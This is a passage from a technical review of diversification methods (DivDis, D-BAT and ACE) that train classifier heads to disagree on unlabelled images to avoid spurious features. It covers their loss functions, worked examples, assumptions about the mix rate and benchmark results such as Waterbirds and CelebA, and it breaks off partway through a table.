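Suppose the first network has a confidence of 0.9 and the second can choose any probability for each image. If α is at most 0.25, the second network minimises the total loss by giving the correct label for the cow on grass a probability of 1. If α is 1, the best probability is only 0.75, because partly contradicting the first network lowers the total loss. If the first network's confidence is 0.99 instead, the best probability falls below 1 once α exceeds about 0.02. This helps explain why α sometimes has to be tiny.

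Pagliardini and colleagues used values from 1 down to 0.000001. They give two other reasons for small values. Large networks can more easily find ways to disagree on the target images without using different features. And when the target data are close to the source data, the first network may classify most target images correctly, so strong pressure to disagree would make the second network misclassify them.

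### Training networks in sequence

D-BAT first trains one network in the ordinary way and freezes it. It then trains a second to disagree with the first, a third to disagree with the first two on average, and so on. Pagliardini and colleagues also tried training two networks together, but this was unstable and tended to produce more complex solutions. Joint training could also leave them without an ordinary network, which they wanted to keep because the simple feature it relies on may be the right one.

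When there are more than two classes, D-BAT takes the new network's most probable class and combines all the others into one. If the most probable class is "cow", an earlier network counts as disagreeing more the more probability it gives to the other classes.

With only two classes, a third network cannot disagree with both of the first two when they disagree with each other. If they label a cow on sand differently, the third gets its lowest loss by giving each label a probability of 0.5. On a cow on grass, where the first two agree, the third can reduce the disagreement loss only by contradicting both. It may therefore learn to be undecided or wrong instead of learning a third feature.

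The order of training is a separate choice from the loss. To compare the losses fairly, *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (Benoit, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) introduces a version of DivDis that trains its hypotheses one after another.

The D-BAT loss is a sum over individual images, so it is meaningful even for a very small batch. Pagliardini and colleagues argue that mutual information, by contrast, depends on the whole set of predictions and needs most of the data for a good estimate. DivDis nevertheless estimates it from one batch at a time.

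D-BAT requires a lot of computation, mainly because it trains a complete network for each hypothesis. Pagliardini and colleagues spent about two weeks training on their three datasets of natural images and searching for good settings, using a V100 GPU. Rubinstein, Scimeca and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection*, call this general approach computationally demanding.

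### ACE: disagreement on selected images

ACE (Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation) lets the heads agree on most target images. The user sets a lower bound, such as 10%, on the mix rate, which is the share of target images that are disputed. ACE then chooses which images to treat as disputed.

Two heads can disagree about an image in two ways. The first can predict "cow" and the second "camel", or the reverse. Each possibility is a dispute group, with one label for each head. For every batch of target images, ACE does the following:

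1. For each image and each group, it multiplies the probabilities that the two heads give to their labels in that group.
2. For each group, it selects the k images with the highest products. By default, k is the batch size times the lower bound, divided by the number of groups and rounded down.
3. It trains both heads on the selected images as if the group's labels were correct. Labels that a model supplies for its own training are called pseudo-labels.

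If a group has the labels c₁ and c₂, the target loss is

loss = sum over groups of λ × average over the k selected images of [ −ln p₁(c₁) − ln p₂(c₂) ]

With a batch of 64 images and a bound of 0.1, ACE selects three images for each group. The other images do not contribute to the target loss.

With a bound of 0.5, ACE selects one image per group in the four-image example. For the group in which the background head predicts "cow" and the animal head predicts "camel", it selects the camel on grass, where the product of the two heads' probabilities is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. The loss is only −2 ln 0.9, or about 0.21, because both heads already favour their assigned labels. The cow on sand adds the same amount for the other group, for a total of 0.42.

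If the second head is a copy of the first, every image has a product of 0.09, because one head gives its assigned label a probability of only 0.1. The loss is 2.41 per group, about 4.8 in total. The opposite head has a total loss of 0.42, the same as the animal head, because ACE selects only one image per group. Here too, the source labels must rule out the opposite head.

### How ACE finds the disputed images

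ACE can use the heads' uncertainty to find the disputed images, which are not marked in advance. Suppose both heads initially rely on a mixture of animal and background. For a cow on grass, they both give the same label a probability of 0.9, but for a cow on sand they give each label 0.5. The product is 0.09 for the cow on grass and 0.25 for the cow on sand, so ACE selects the second image and trains the heads to disagree about it.

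Small differences between the heads have a similar effect. Two background heads might be almost identical, except that for the cow on sand the first gives "cow" a probability of 0.1 and the second gives it 0.15. That image then has the highest product for one of the groups, so ACE trains the second head to predict "cow" for it. If the initial difference concerns an irrelevant detail, such as lighting, ACE can amplify that instead.

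The selections are least reliable at the start of training, before the heads have learned anything. Daniels and colleagues therefore start with a bound of zero and raise it in equal steps after each pass through the data, up to the chosen value. The heads first learn mainly from the source labels, then disagree on gradually more images. This schedule helped much more with a final bound of 0.5 than with one of 0.1.

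Selecting equal numbers from each group can also cause problems. In the version of the CelebA celebrity photographs that Daniels and colleagues used, one kind of dispute covers 49% of the target images and the other only 1%. For such unbalanced data, they use a variant that ranks all image-group combinations together and selects those with the highest products. But nearly all the images it selects might come from the common group.

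ACE trains both heads at once on a shared backbone. Its pseudo-labels are fixed targets within each step, which Daniels and colleagues say keeps joint training stable. For image and text tasks, they used batches of 32 source and 64 target examples, so each step processed three times as many examples as source training alone. The selection adds little computation with two heads, the number used in all their experiments. But F heads and two classes give 2ᶠ − 2 dispute groups, which is 6 for three heads and 1,022 for ten.

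### Comparing the losses

The next table gives the target loss when the first head uses the background. It adds a fourth candidate, an undecided head that gives both labels a probability of 0.5 on every target image. The last column shows ACE with a lower bound of 1, which amounts to assuming that all four images are disputed.

| Second head | MI, from labels | MI, from probabilities | D-BAT | ACE, one image per group | ACE, two images per group |
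|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy | 0.69 | 0.22 | 1.71 | 4.82 | 4.82 |
| Animal | 0 | 0 | 0.96 | 0.42 | 2.62 |
| Opposite | 0.69 | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| Undecided | – | 0 | 0.69 | 1.60 | 1.60 |

Mutual information computed from probabilities gives the undecided head and the animal head equally good scores, and D-BAT gives the undecided head a better score. Of the three losses, only ACE with a suitable bound gives the animal head a clearly better score, because its pseudo-labels reward confidence on disputed images.

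If the bound is too high, ACE loses this advantage. When it has to find two images for each group, there aren't enough disputed images, so it also selects images on which the animal and the background agree. This raises the animal head's loss from 0.42 to 2.62, and ACE ranks it below both the opposite and the undecided heads.

### What each loss assumes about the target data

Daniels and colleagues compare the three methods using the idea of a proper scoring rule. A loss is proper here if the correct set of hypotheses achieves the lowest possible value. If the two features are the animal and the background, no pair of heads should have a lower loss than a perfect animal head and a perfect background head.

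Suppose there are 100 target images: 45 cows on grass, 45 camels on sand, 5 cows on sand and 5 camels on grass. The mix rate is 0.1. A perfect pair of heads, each completely certain of its answers, disagrees on 10 images.

Their mutual information is 0.37. To reach the minimum of zero while each head still predicts both labels equally often, they would have to disagree on 50 images, although only 10 are really disputed. For two heads and two classes, Daniels and colleagues prove that DivDis is proper only if the features are statistically independent on the target data. When both features are evenly balanced, this requires a mix rate of 0.5. If 80% of the animals were cows and 90% of the backgrounds were grass, the required mix rate would be 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.26.

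The D-BAT loss is infinite for the perfect pair because the heads agree with complete certainty on 90 images. The loss is proper only at a mix rate of 1, when every target image is disputed. Pagliardini and colleagues also assume such data in their own theorem about learning different features. In the theorem, two features match the label on the source data, the first network uses one of them, and the features conflict on every target example. The best second network then uses the other feature.

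The ACE loss is zero for the perfect pair if the bound is 0.1 or lower, because every selected image is then truly disputed. With a bound of 0.5, ACE would select 25 images of each kind when there are only 5. ACE is proper exactly when the bound for each group does not exceed the group's true share. It therefore needs only a minimum, which the user still has to know or guess, whereas the other two need one particular mix rate.

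A loss that is not proper can still be useful. At a mix rate of 0.1, mutual information still ranks the perfect pair well above two copies, which score 0.69. The source loss also limits how far the heads can move towards a pair that scores better on the target images. The proofs show which solution scores best on each target loss, but they don't show which one training will reach. Benoit and colleagues' experiments test how performance changes with the mix rate.

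The proof for ACE also treats the target data as one complete set, but training selects images from small batches. Suppose the true mix rate and the bound are both 0.1, and the disputed images are split evenly between the two groups. ACE then requires three images from each group in a batch of 64, but a random batch has about a 37% chance of containing fewer than three from a given group. A bound somewhat below the expected mix rate is therefore safer than one equal to it.

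### A proper loss can still accept the wrong pair

If a loss is proper, no pair of heads has a lower loss than the correct pair, but other pairs may tie with it. Daniels and colleagues point out that even ordinary training is proper in this sense, because the perfect animal and background heads both fit every source label. Two background heads also fit every source label, so they tie with the correct pair.

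ACE rules out two identical heads but not every wrong pair. Suppose the second head follows the background except in the darkest photographs, where it reverses its answer. The head still fits every source label if the source data contain no such photographs, and the pair can also have an ACE loss of zero if enough of the target images are dark. Daniels and colleagues acknowledge that heads may learn to disagree because of unrelated features like brightness.

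They also hope that ACE makes the heads more likely to learn the intended features, because it rewards confident answers. This reward tends to move decision boundaries away from groups of similar images and into the gaps between them, which helps if the intended features also divide the data into well-separated groups. A blend of animal and background would then be a poor solution, because its boundary would cut through the disputed images.

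ACE relies on an extra assumption, that the data has gaps. Daniels and colleagues' version of Lee and colleagues' task with points in a square had such gaps because it replaced the evenly filled quadrants with four tight clusters.

### When the first network uses both features

D-BAT also makes an assumption about the first network, which is that it relies mainly on one feature. Suppose it has learned a mixture and gives both labels a probability of 0.5 for the cow on sand. The expression inside the D-BAT logarithm is then

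0.5 × (1 − p₂) + 0.5 × p₂ = 0.5

The result does not depend on p₂, so the second network gets no training signal from the disputed image. It gets one only from images such as the cow on grass, where the first network is confident, and there D-BAT pushes it towards the wrong answer. Daniels and colleagues likewise argue that training networks in sequence works poorly when ordinary training does not strongly favour one feature. Simplicity bias usually makes the intended feature harder to find, but it helps D-BAT by giving the second network a clear prediction to disagree with.

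Pagliardini and colleagues argue that mutual information is the wrong measure of diversity, but their test shows only that DivDis is unsuitable when the intended classifiers disagree on every target image. On points in a square, they fixed the first classifier as the horizontal line and trained a second with each loss. The D-BAT loss produced the vertical line, as intended, while mutual information produced the diagonal. Their unlabelled data covered only the two quadrants where the vertical and horizontal classifiers always give opposite answers, so those two classifiers had maximum mutual information. Lee and colleagues' target data covered all four quadrants, which makes the same two classifiers independent.

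### Choosing the unlabelled images

According to Pagliardini and colleagues, D-BAT needs unlabelled images in which the features occur in different combinations from those in the labelled images. The unlabelled images do not have to come from the place where the classifier will be used. In one experiment, the labelled images paired handwritten digits with cars and trucks, while the unlabelled ones paired digits with subjects such as frogs and cats. These images still helped, though less than unlabelled images of cars and trucks did.

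Creating suitable images artificially is harder. For a task with two input coordinates, Pagliardini and colleagues moved the labelled points slightly to places where the networks disagreed. They report that this does not work for deep networks on complex inputs such as images. These networks are so sensitive that some tiny change will nearly always make them disagree, whatever features they use.

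*Breaking Diversity Collapse in Spiking Pseudo-Ensembles for Efficient OOD Detection* describes another artificial source of images for the heads to disagree on. Each training image has a 30% chance of being blurred. The heads learn the correct labels of the clear images, and a separate loss term pushes their predictions apart on the blurred ones. The method aims to detect unfamiliar images, and disagreement on degraded inputs may be useful for that. But blurring would not help to separate an animal classifier from a background classifier, because a blurred photo of a cow on grass still shows the two together.

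Pagliardini and colleagues also warn that D-BAT fails to produce different features when telling unlabelled images from source images is easier than learning a new feature. Suppose all the unlabelled photographs came from a different camera. A second network could learn to follow the background in source photographs and reverse that answer in unlabelled ones. It would fit every source label, and its D-BAT loss in the four-image example would be 0.20, compared with 0.96 for the animal classifier.

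Mutual information would still penalise this complete reversal, but it would not penalise a head that reversed its answers on a suitable half of the target images, such as the brighter half. ACE would not penalise either head if it gave confident opposite answers on enough images of both groups. All three methods therefore work best with unlabelled images that look like the source images but combine the features in new ways.

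## Do heads trained to disagree rely less on spurious features?

One of the heads usually relies less on the spurious feature, provided that training includes unlabelled images on which the spurious and intended features imply different labels. The other head tends to rely on the spurious feature, so the heads' average may still depend on it even if one head does well. The gains are smaller and less certain when the labelled data already contain exceptions to the correlation between the spurious feature and the label.

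DivDis and D-BAT both date from 2022, and their original results are now mainly of historical interest. A 2025 study compared them directly with each other and with ACE.

### The benchmarks

| Benchmark | What the classifier should predict | Misleading feature |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Waterbird or landbird | Water or land in the background |
| CelebA | Blond hair or not | Whether the person is a man or a woman |
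| MultiNLI | Whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither | Negation words such as "never" |
| Paired images | The vehicle or item of clothing in one half | The handwritten digit in the other half |
| Coloured digits | The digit | Its colour |
| Camelyon17 | Tumour or normal tissue | Unspecified differences between hospitals |
| Office-Home | Which of 65 everyday objects an image shows | Unspecified differences between styles of image |

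Waterbirds images are pictures of birds pasted onto photographs of water or land. Of the 4,795 training images, 3,498 show landbirds on land, 1,057 waterbirds on water, 184 landbirds on water and 56 waterbirds on land. Lee and colleagues list the same four counts with landbirds and waterbirds swapped, but *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026) confirms that 56 images show waterbirds on land.

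In the validation and test images, half the birds of each kind appear on land and half on water. Waterbirds on land make up only about a tenth of these images, so a classifier could get every one of them wrong and still be about 90% accurate. Most of this literature therefore reports worst-group accuracy, which would be zero for that classifier.

In the complete versions of Waterbirds, CelebA and MultiNLI, the target data contains exceptions but the labelled data does not. For their complete versions of CelebA, Daniels and colleagues kept hair colour and gender, while Lee and colleagues used other pairs of attributes, such as an open mouth as the label and lipstick as the misleading feature.

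Camelyon17 and Office-Home have no deliberately added spurious feature. A higher score on either shows that a classifier is more accurate on images from new hospitals (Camelyon17) or in new styles (Office-Home), but only suggests that it relies less on spurious features.

### DivDis under complete correlation

The table gives the worst-group accuracy that Lee and colleagues report for the complete versions. Group DRO concentrates training on whichever group currently has the highest loss.

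| Dataset (label, misleading feature) | Ordinary training | Group DRO | DivDis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 7.0% | 47.1% | 82.4% |
| CelebA (open mouth, lipstick) | 57.0% | 59.3% | 85.6% |
| CelebA (attractive, smiling) | 41.1% | 61.3% | 68.5% |
| CelebA (wavy hair, high cheekbones) | 71.9% | 83.7% | 67.1% |
| CelebA (heavy make-up, big lips) | 23.0% | 21.7% | 73.5% |
| MultiNLI | 22.8% | 39.8% | 71.5% |

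Unlike the other two methods, DivDis trained on the unlabelled target validation set and used 16 target labels to choose between its two heads. Group DRO depends on labelled examples that break the spurious correlation, and these datasets have none. Lee and colleagues themselves call the comparison naive. The comparison shows that the task is close to impossible without target data, but not that DivDis uses target data better than another method would.

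The ordinary ensemble of two networks is a better baseline than ordinary training because Lee and colleagues also used target labels to choose between its members. DivDis beats the ensemble's 36.0% on Waterbirds by 46 points, which is still a very large lead, though smaller than its 75-point lead over the 7.0% for ordinary training. Even before that choice, the ensemble did far better than ordinary training, and the paper does not explain why.

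DivDis did worse than ordinary training at classifying wavy hair. Ordinary training already had a worst-group accuracy of 71.9% on this task, so its classifier probably relied mostly on the hair. Training heads to disagree helps little when networks learn the intended feature anyway, and it can make the classifier worse.

### Four target labels against 128

Lee and colleagues also compared DivDis with two baselines that used labelled target images. One added these images, all from the minority groups, to the data for ordinary training. The other, last-layer retraining, trained an ordinary network and then refitted only its final layer on a small set with equal numbers of images from every group. On the complete versions of Waterbirds and CelebA, DivDis with 4 target labels beat both baselines with 128.

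This is a strong result, but the three methods had different information. DivDis also had the unlabelled target images, while the baselines had images picked by group, which requires someone to know the background as well as the bird. Last-layer retraining was also at a disadvantage because its network's main training data contained no exceptions, so its features may have contained little about the birds.

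DivDis needs so few labels because it only has to choose between two classifiers that are already trained. On the paired digits and vehicles, one label was enough to pick the right head. That head was more than 75% accurate on the vehicles, while ordinary training and Group DRO did no better than guessing. As Lee and colleagues added exceptions to the labelled data, the other methods caught up.

DivDis did worse when there were four features to find. On the four-tile collages, when the tiles varied independently in the unlabelled data, the best of four heads reached 99.4% accuracy on digits, 75.1% on house numbers, 66.1% on clothing and 53.4% on vehicles. Guessing gives 50%, so no head learned much about the vehicles. These figures use oracle selection. With only two heads, accuracy was lower on house numbers, clothing and vehicles.

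### DivDis when the labels contain exceptions

On the ordinary versions of Waterbirds and CelebA, the result depends on how the methods are tuned. Lee and colleagues compared DivDis with published results for several other methods, the strongest of which was Just Train Twice (JTT). JTT trains an ordinary network, then trains a second one with extra weight on the examples the first got wrong. All the figures are worst-group accuracies.

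| Method | Waterbirds, tuned on worst group | Waterbirds, tuned on average | CelebA, tuned on worst group | CelebA, tuned on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JTT | 86.7% | 62.5% | 81.1% | 40.6% |
| DivDis | 85.6% | 81.0% | 55.0% | 55.0% |

Tuning on the worst group requires validation images with group labels, which record both the bird and the background. With those labels, JTT was slightly better than DivDis on Waterbirds and far better on CelebA, even though it used no unlabelled target images. Without them, DivDis was better on both. DivDis has the advantage here of needing less information for tuning, but it requires unlabelled target images and a few target labels.

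Lee and colleagues say that accuracy on labelled source data is enough to tune DivDis, because it rose and fell with worst-group accuracy in their tests on the standard versions of Waterbirds and CelebA. Daniels and colleagues expect this to fail when the spurious feature is completely correlated with the label, since a classifier that uses only the background would also have perfect source accuracy. In their experiments, DivDis's source loss was roughly uncorrelated with its test error.

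The chest X-rays are a more realistic test because the misleading drains occurred naturally. DivDis raised the AUC for patients without a drain from 0.717 to 0.737. Pseudo-labelling, in which a network trains on its own predictions for unlabelled images, reached 0.721. The improvement from DivDis is small, and it required knowing which images had drains, because Lee and colleagues chose the unlabelled images so that half of them showed one.

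On Camelyon17, DivDis was 90.4% accurate on images from a new hospital. The best of five other methods that also used unlabelled images reached 86.7%, and the other four scored between 67.7% and 77.9%. This is one of the fairer comparisons in the paper, although DivDis still used target labels to choose its head.

### D-BAT's original results

Pagliardini and colleagues tested D-BAT with unlabelled images from the same distribution as the test images and with images from a different distribution, such as another hospital. The table gives average accuracy.

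| Dataset | Ordinary, matching images | D-BAT, matching images | Ordinary, different images | D-BAT, different images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits | 12.3% | 90.2% | 27.1% | 90.1% |
| Digit and clothing | 52.9% | 94.8% | 52.9% | 89.0% |
| Digit and vehicle | 50.0% | 73.3% | 50.0% | 58.0% |
| Waterbirds | 86.0% | 88.7% | – | – |
| Office-Home | 50.4% | 51.1% | 51.7% | 51.7% |
| Camelyon17 | 80.3% | 93.1% | 80.3% | 88.8% |

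In the first three datasets, the spurious feature is completely correlated with the label, and D-BAT did much better than ordinary training on all three. Most of the gain on vehicles disappeared when the unlabelled images showed frogs, cats and other subjects. On Waterbirds, where the labelled data contain exceptions to the correlation, the gain was under three points. On Office-Home, it was no larger than the noise.

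For each D-BAT figure, Pagliardini and colleagues used whichever of two networks was more accurate on labelled validation images. In the three artificial datasets, the misleading feature was random in those images, so accuracy on them showed which network had learned the intended feature. On the natural datasets, the ordinary networks were tuned with the same validation labels, so the comparison is fair in its use of labels, but only D-BAT trained on the unlabelled images.

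The Waterbirds figure is an average, so it is a poor measure of D-BAT's accuracy on waterbirds on land. D-BAT could have misclassified nearly all of them and still scored 88.7%.

DivDis and D-BAT did about equally well on Camelyon17 when both used unlabelled images from the validation hospital. DivDis reached 90.4%, with a spread of 1.8 points, and D-BAT reached 88.8%, with a spread of 1.4. D-BAT reached 93.1% when it used unlabelled images from the test hospital instead.

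### DivDis, D-BAT and ACE on ordinary Waterbirds

Daniels and colleagues ran all three methods on the ordinary version of Waterbirds. "ACE 0.1" and "ACE 0.5" are ACE with lower bounds of 0.1 and 0.5 on the mix rate. Background accuracy measures how well one of the two heads predicts the background, even though all the training labels were for the bird.

| Method | Average accuracy on birds | Background accuracy | Worst-group accuracy on birds |
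|---|---|---|---|
| ACE 0.5 | 92.8 ± 0.4 | 90.7 ± 1.1 | 70.9 ± 2.3 |
| DivDis | 91.0 ± 3.2 | 72.9 ± 1.3 | 67.7 ± 8.1 |
| ACE 0.1 | 88.9 ± 1.3 | 74.0 ± 3.6 | 53.9 ± 12.8 |
| Ordinary training | 84.7 ± 2.9 | 63.1 ± 2.9 | 51.1 ± 10.2 |
| D-BAT | 60.2 ± 19.4 | 68.7 ± 1.5 | 33.1 ± 23.4 |

ACE 0.5 and DivDis both improved on ordinary training. Their worst-group accuracies differ by only 3.2 points, well within the spread of the DivDis results. ACE 0.5 separated the two features more cleanly, since its other head predicted the background much better than DivDis's did.

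The ranking depends heavily on the target data. Half of the target images are disputed, so a bound of 0.5 was exactly right for ACE. With the more cautious bound of 0.1, ACE was hardly better than ordinary training. The bird and the background are also statistically independent in these images, as DivDis assumes. D-BAT assumes that every target image is disputed, which is not true here.

Daniels and colleagues also gave D-BAT's disagreement loss a weight of 0.15, carried over from their experiments with complete correlations. That is 1,500 times the weight of 0.0001 that Pagliardini and colleagues, who invented D-BAT, found best on ordinary Waterbirds. Pagliardini and colleagues used labelled validation data to choose their weight, while Daniels and colleagues deliberately tuned without target labels. The low score is therefore good evidence that D-BAT is hard to tune without target labels,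 but weak evidence about how well it works when tuned with them.

Tuning may also explain why DivDis scored 67.7% here but at least 81.0% in Lee and colleagues' own test, where they used labelled target data to choose the settings. Daniels and colleagues also relied on target labels, using test labels to decide which head to score on birds and which on backgrounds (oracle selection).

In a further experiment, one head trained on background labels and the other on bird labels. D-BAT's average accuracy on birds rose from 60.2% to 89.6%, and its worst-group accuracy from 33.1% to 50.3%. Daniels and colleagues think D-BAT benefited because its first network relied more purely on the background. ACE 0.5's worst-group accuracy rose to 75.6%, while DivDis's stayed about the same at 66.9%.

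### One good member and the average

Nearly all of these figures describe the better of two classifiers. The average of the two could be much less accurate. For example, averaging a perfect bird classifier with an equally confident background classifier would produce a tie on every image where the two disagree. With ties broken at random, the average would be 75% accurate overall on the Waterbirds test images and 50% accurate on each of the two groups where the classifiers disagree.

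D-BAT's results show a milder version of this. On Waterbirds, the better network was 88.7% accurate and averaging the two networks gave 87.5%, compared with 85.8% for an ordinary ensemble. On Camelyon17, the figures were 93.1%, 91.9% and 80.9%. Averaging kept most of the benefit on both datasets, probably because neither network relied completely on a misleading feature. Pagliardini and colleagues report no ensemble scores for the datasets with complete correlations.

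### Generated images in place of target images

In *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with Diffusion Counterfactuals and Diverse Ensembles*, Scimeca, Rubinstein and colleagues (2023) tried to avoid using target images. Their method, DiffDiv, trains a diffusion model on the labelled data and makes the classifiers disagree on the images it generates. A diffusion model turns random noise into an image in many small steps.

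The labelled images contain only matching features, and fully trained generators mostly produced matching features too. Partly trained generators also produced new combinations, such as shapes in colours that they never had in the training data. If training stopped too early, the images did not resemble the data at all. Scimeca and colleagues therefore stopped training between these two points and used 3,000 generated images.

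One study trained ensembles of 100 networks on three datasets and measured how many networks stopped relying mainly on the shortcut. It tested five disagreement losses, including the mutual information loss from DivDis, on generated images and on real images with uncorrelated features.

| Dataset (shortcut) | Real images, DivDis loss | Generated images, DivDis loss | Real images, best loss | Generated images, best loss |
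|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple shapes (colour) | 14% | 6% | 16% | 11% |
| UTKFace photographs (ethnicity) | 6% | 2% | 38% | 23% |
| CelebA (pale skin) | 0% | 0% | 14% | 9% |

Without a disagreement loss, all 100 networks relied on the shortcut in every dataset. Training networks to disagree on generated images led some to avoid it, though fewer than with real images, and most still used it. The DivDis loss had no effect on CelebA, even with real images. On UTKFace, using more real images raised the share of DivDis networks that avoided the shortcut from 6% to 24%.

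Some of the networks that stopped relying on the shortcut had not learned anything useful. Scimeca and colleagues tested each network on one set of images per feature and assigned it to the feature on which it was most accurate, so a network could be assigned to a different feature just because it got worse at the shortcut. The loss that did best with generated CelebA images lowered the networks' average accuracy on ordinary validation images from 85.7% to 65.0%, on a task where guessing gives 50%.

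The ensemble as a whole became only slightly more accurate on the features other than the shortcut, gaining 3 to 8 points on the shapes, 3 to 5 on UTKFace and 0.5 to 2 on CelebA, depending on the loss.

DiffDiv also depends more on target data than it appears to. Scimeca and colleagues chose the strength of each disagreement loss using real images with uncorrelated features, which a user who needed the generator would not have. However, they suggest deciding when to stop training the generator by monitoring the ensemble's diversity and validation accuracy, which does not require such images.

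### Retraining the last layer

Training heads to disagree may be unnecessary if an ordinary network already learns the intended feature. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) found that ordinary networks learn features of both the object and the background, and proposed the last-layer retraining that Lee and colleagues used as a baseline. This method changes only how much weight the final layer gives each feature.

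It needs a small labelled set with equal numbers from each group, which can come from the training data. Ordinary Waterbirds has enough exceptions for a balanced set of 224 images, 56 from each group. The complete version has none, so the balanced set has to come from the target data.

Daniels and colleagues did not include last-layer retraining in their Waterbirds comparison, and Lee and colleagues tested it only on complete correlations. These experiments therefore don't show whether training heads to disagree works better than this simple method when the labelled data contain exceptions to the correlation. A fair test would use the same unlabelled images and the same number of target labels for both methods, and would account for the effort of labelling backgrounds.

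Last-layer retraining, like training heads on a frozen backbone, can't recover features that the network discarded before the last layer. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024), in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, point out that these sometimes include important features. They instead retrained a classifier on selected features from all the layers, which significantly improved worst-group accuracy on several benchmarks.

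Changing the mix of training examples is even simpler. *Mind the Tail* (2026), a paper on choosing small training sets, reports that worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 52.3% with a random selection to 63.7% with a random selection containing a larger share of exceptions. The method required group labels but no disagreement loss. The gain is not directly comparable with the others because the training sets were smaller.

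### Newer methods and the information they use

Under complete correlation, identifying the stable feature requires additional information. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) studies methods that train on labelled data from several environments, such as different hospitals. If the spurious correlation is the same in every environment, even unlimited data may not be enough to identify the stable feature. The paper also predicts that a few varied environments can be more informative than many similar ones.

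Yunis tried to find different hypotheses without target images by making networks differ only on difficult training examples. The networks either found the same solutions as ordinary reruns or picked up other spurious correlations.

Other recent methods get the information from pretrained vision-language models. In *Learning Robust Classifiers with Self-Guided Spurious Correlation Mitigation*, Zheng, Ye and Zhang (2024) used such a model to describe each training image, then extracted attributes such as "tree branch" from the descriptions. They checked whether an ordinary classifier's accuracy on each class differed between images with and without each attribute, and used the results to relabel and rebalance the training data. This needs no group labels, but it does need some images that break the correlation. If every waterbird is on water, the classifier's accuracy on waterbirds can't be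 compared with and without water.

One can also tell a modern model what the label means, which the labels alone don't specify. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026) tests a vision-language model, Qwen3-VL-Thinking, by giving it each Waterbirds image with a question about the kind of bird and an instruction to ignore the background.

*Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) trains the image features of vision-language models to ignore backgrounds before they learn the bird task. On Waterbirds, the resulting classifiers did almost equally well whether the correlation between bird type and background was 95% or 100%. At 95%, they slightly outperformed last-layer retraining that used group labels.

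Both of these approaches require someone to know that the background is the misleading feature. DivDis, D-BAT and ACE do not require this knowledge during training, as long as the unlabelled images break the correlation between background and label. That makes them more useful for problems like the chest X-rays, where the people who collect the data may not notice the drains until the classifier has failed.

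## When does disagreement lead to the wrong hypothesis?

Training for disagreement goes wrong when an unintended hypothesis fits the source labels, satisfies the disagreement loss at least as well as the intended one, and is easier for the network to learn. Whether such a hypothesis exists depends on the network's architecture and pretraining, and on the mix rate, because DivDis and D-BAT each work best at a different one. Benoit and colleagues found that training more than two hypotheses did not make up for these weaknesses in either method.

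### How the mix rate turns the boundary

Benoit and colleagues start from the task with points in a square, where the source points fill the upper-left and lower-right quadrants and the true boundary is the vertical line. They assume that the first hypothesis has learned the spurious boundary, the horizontal line, and work out which line the second hypothesis learns under each loss. They use their sequential version of DivDis.

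The two lines give different labels to points in the upper-right and lower-left quadrants. At a mix rate of 1, all the target points lie in those two quadrants, while at 0.5 they are spread evenly over the whole square.

The DivDis loss is lowest when the two hypotheses disagree on exactly half of the target points. At a mix rate of 0.5, the vertical line disagrees with the horizontal line on half of them. At a mix rate of 1, the two lines disagree on every point, so the loss is lower for the diagonal, which disagrees with the horizontal line on half of the disputed points and mislabels the other half. For any mix rate m between 0.5 and 1, the second boundary correctly labels a fraction 1/(2m) of the disputed points.

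The D-BAT loss is lowest when the hypotheses disagree on every target point. At a mix rate of 1, the vertical line disagrees with the horizontal line on every target point and also fits the source labels. At lower mix rates, some target points lie in the source quadrants, where disagreeing with the horizontal line means contradicting the source labels. The proof assumes completely certain predictions, so the loss is infinite if the hypotheses agree on even one target point. The best second hypothesis is then the horizontal line with its labels reversed, regardless of the disagreement loss's weight α.

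| Mix rate | DivDis boundary | Share of the square correct | D-BAT boundary | Share of the square correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Diagonal (45°) | 75% | Vertical | 100% |
| 0.75 | Sloping (56°) | 83% | Reversed horizontal | 50% |
| 0.5 | Vertical (90°) | 100% | Reversed horizontal | 50% |

In experiments with 500 labelled and 5,000 unlabelled points, the classifiers were not fully certain, and D-BAT's boundary turned gradually instead of jumping. The two methods still recovered the true boundary only at their own mix rates. The same happened when Benoit and colleagues replaced the linear classifiers with small neural networks.

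A user could notice D-BAT's failure in this task because the second network misclassifies labelled points. DivDis's failure is harder to notice because the diagonal fits every source label.

### The same test with images

Benoit and colleagues repeated the test on the images that pair digits with vehicles or clothing, varying the mix rate, or how often the two halves conflicted in the unlabelled data. D-BAT was again most accurate at a mix rate of 1 and DivDis at 0.5, and accuracy was up to 30 percentage points lower at other rates. Both methods dropped to chance as the mix rate approached zero, which is unavoidable because disagreement cannot separate the two features without images whose halves conflict.

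Tuning the weight of the disagreement loss did not fix the problem. Benoit and colleagues chose the best weight at each mix rate, using labelled validation images in which the two features were unrelated, and each method still did best at its own mix rate. A real user would not have those labels.

The effect was much weaker on the complete version of CelebA, where the label is hair colour and the spurious feature is gender. D-BAT's average accuracy was 84.6% at a mix rate of 1 and 82.8% at 0.5, while DivDis's was 84.8% and 86.1% at the same rates. Each method did better at the mix rate predicted to suit it, but by less than two points.

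One possible reason is that the mix rate alone does not determine whether two features are independent. In Daniels and colleagues' CelebA data, 98% of the target images at a mix rate of 1 show dark-haired women. Hair colour and gender are then both nearly constant, so knowing one barely helps to predict the other. For these images, the features would be exactly independent at a mix rate of 0.96, not 0.5. If Benoit and colleagues' images were similarly unbalanced, a mix rate of 1 would have suited DivDis fairly well.

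### Many different hypotheses can all be wrong

With two classes, N target images have 2ᴺ possible labellings, and a flexible enough network can fit the source labels while producing any of these labellings. Training many hypotheses that all differ from one another does not guarantee that any of them will be accurate on the target images. Benoit and colleagues prove that there can be 2N − 1 hypotheses, each pair disagreeing on at least half of the target images, with none more accurate than guessing.

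If the disputed photographs are two of cows on sand and two of camels on grass, then N is 4 and there are seven such hypotheses.

| | Cow on sand, 1 | Cow on sand, 2 | Camel on grass, 1 | Camel on grass, 2 | Correct |
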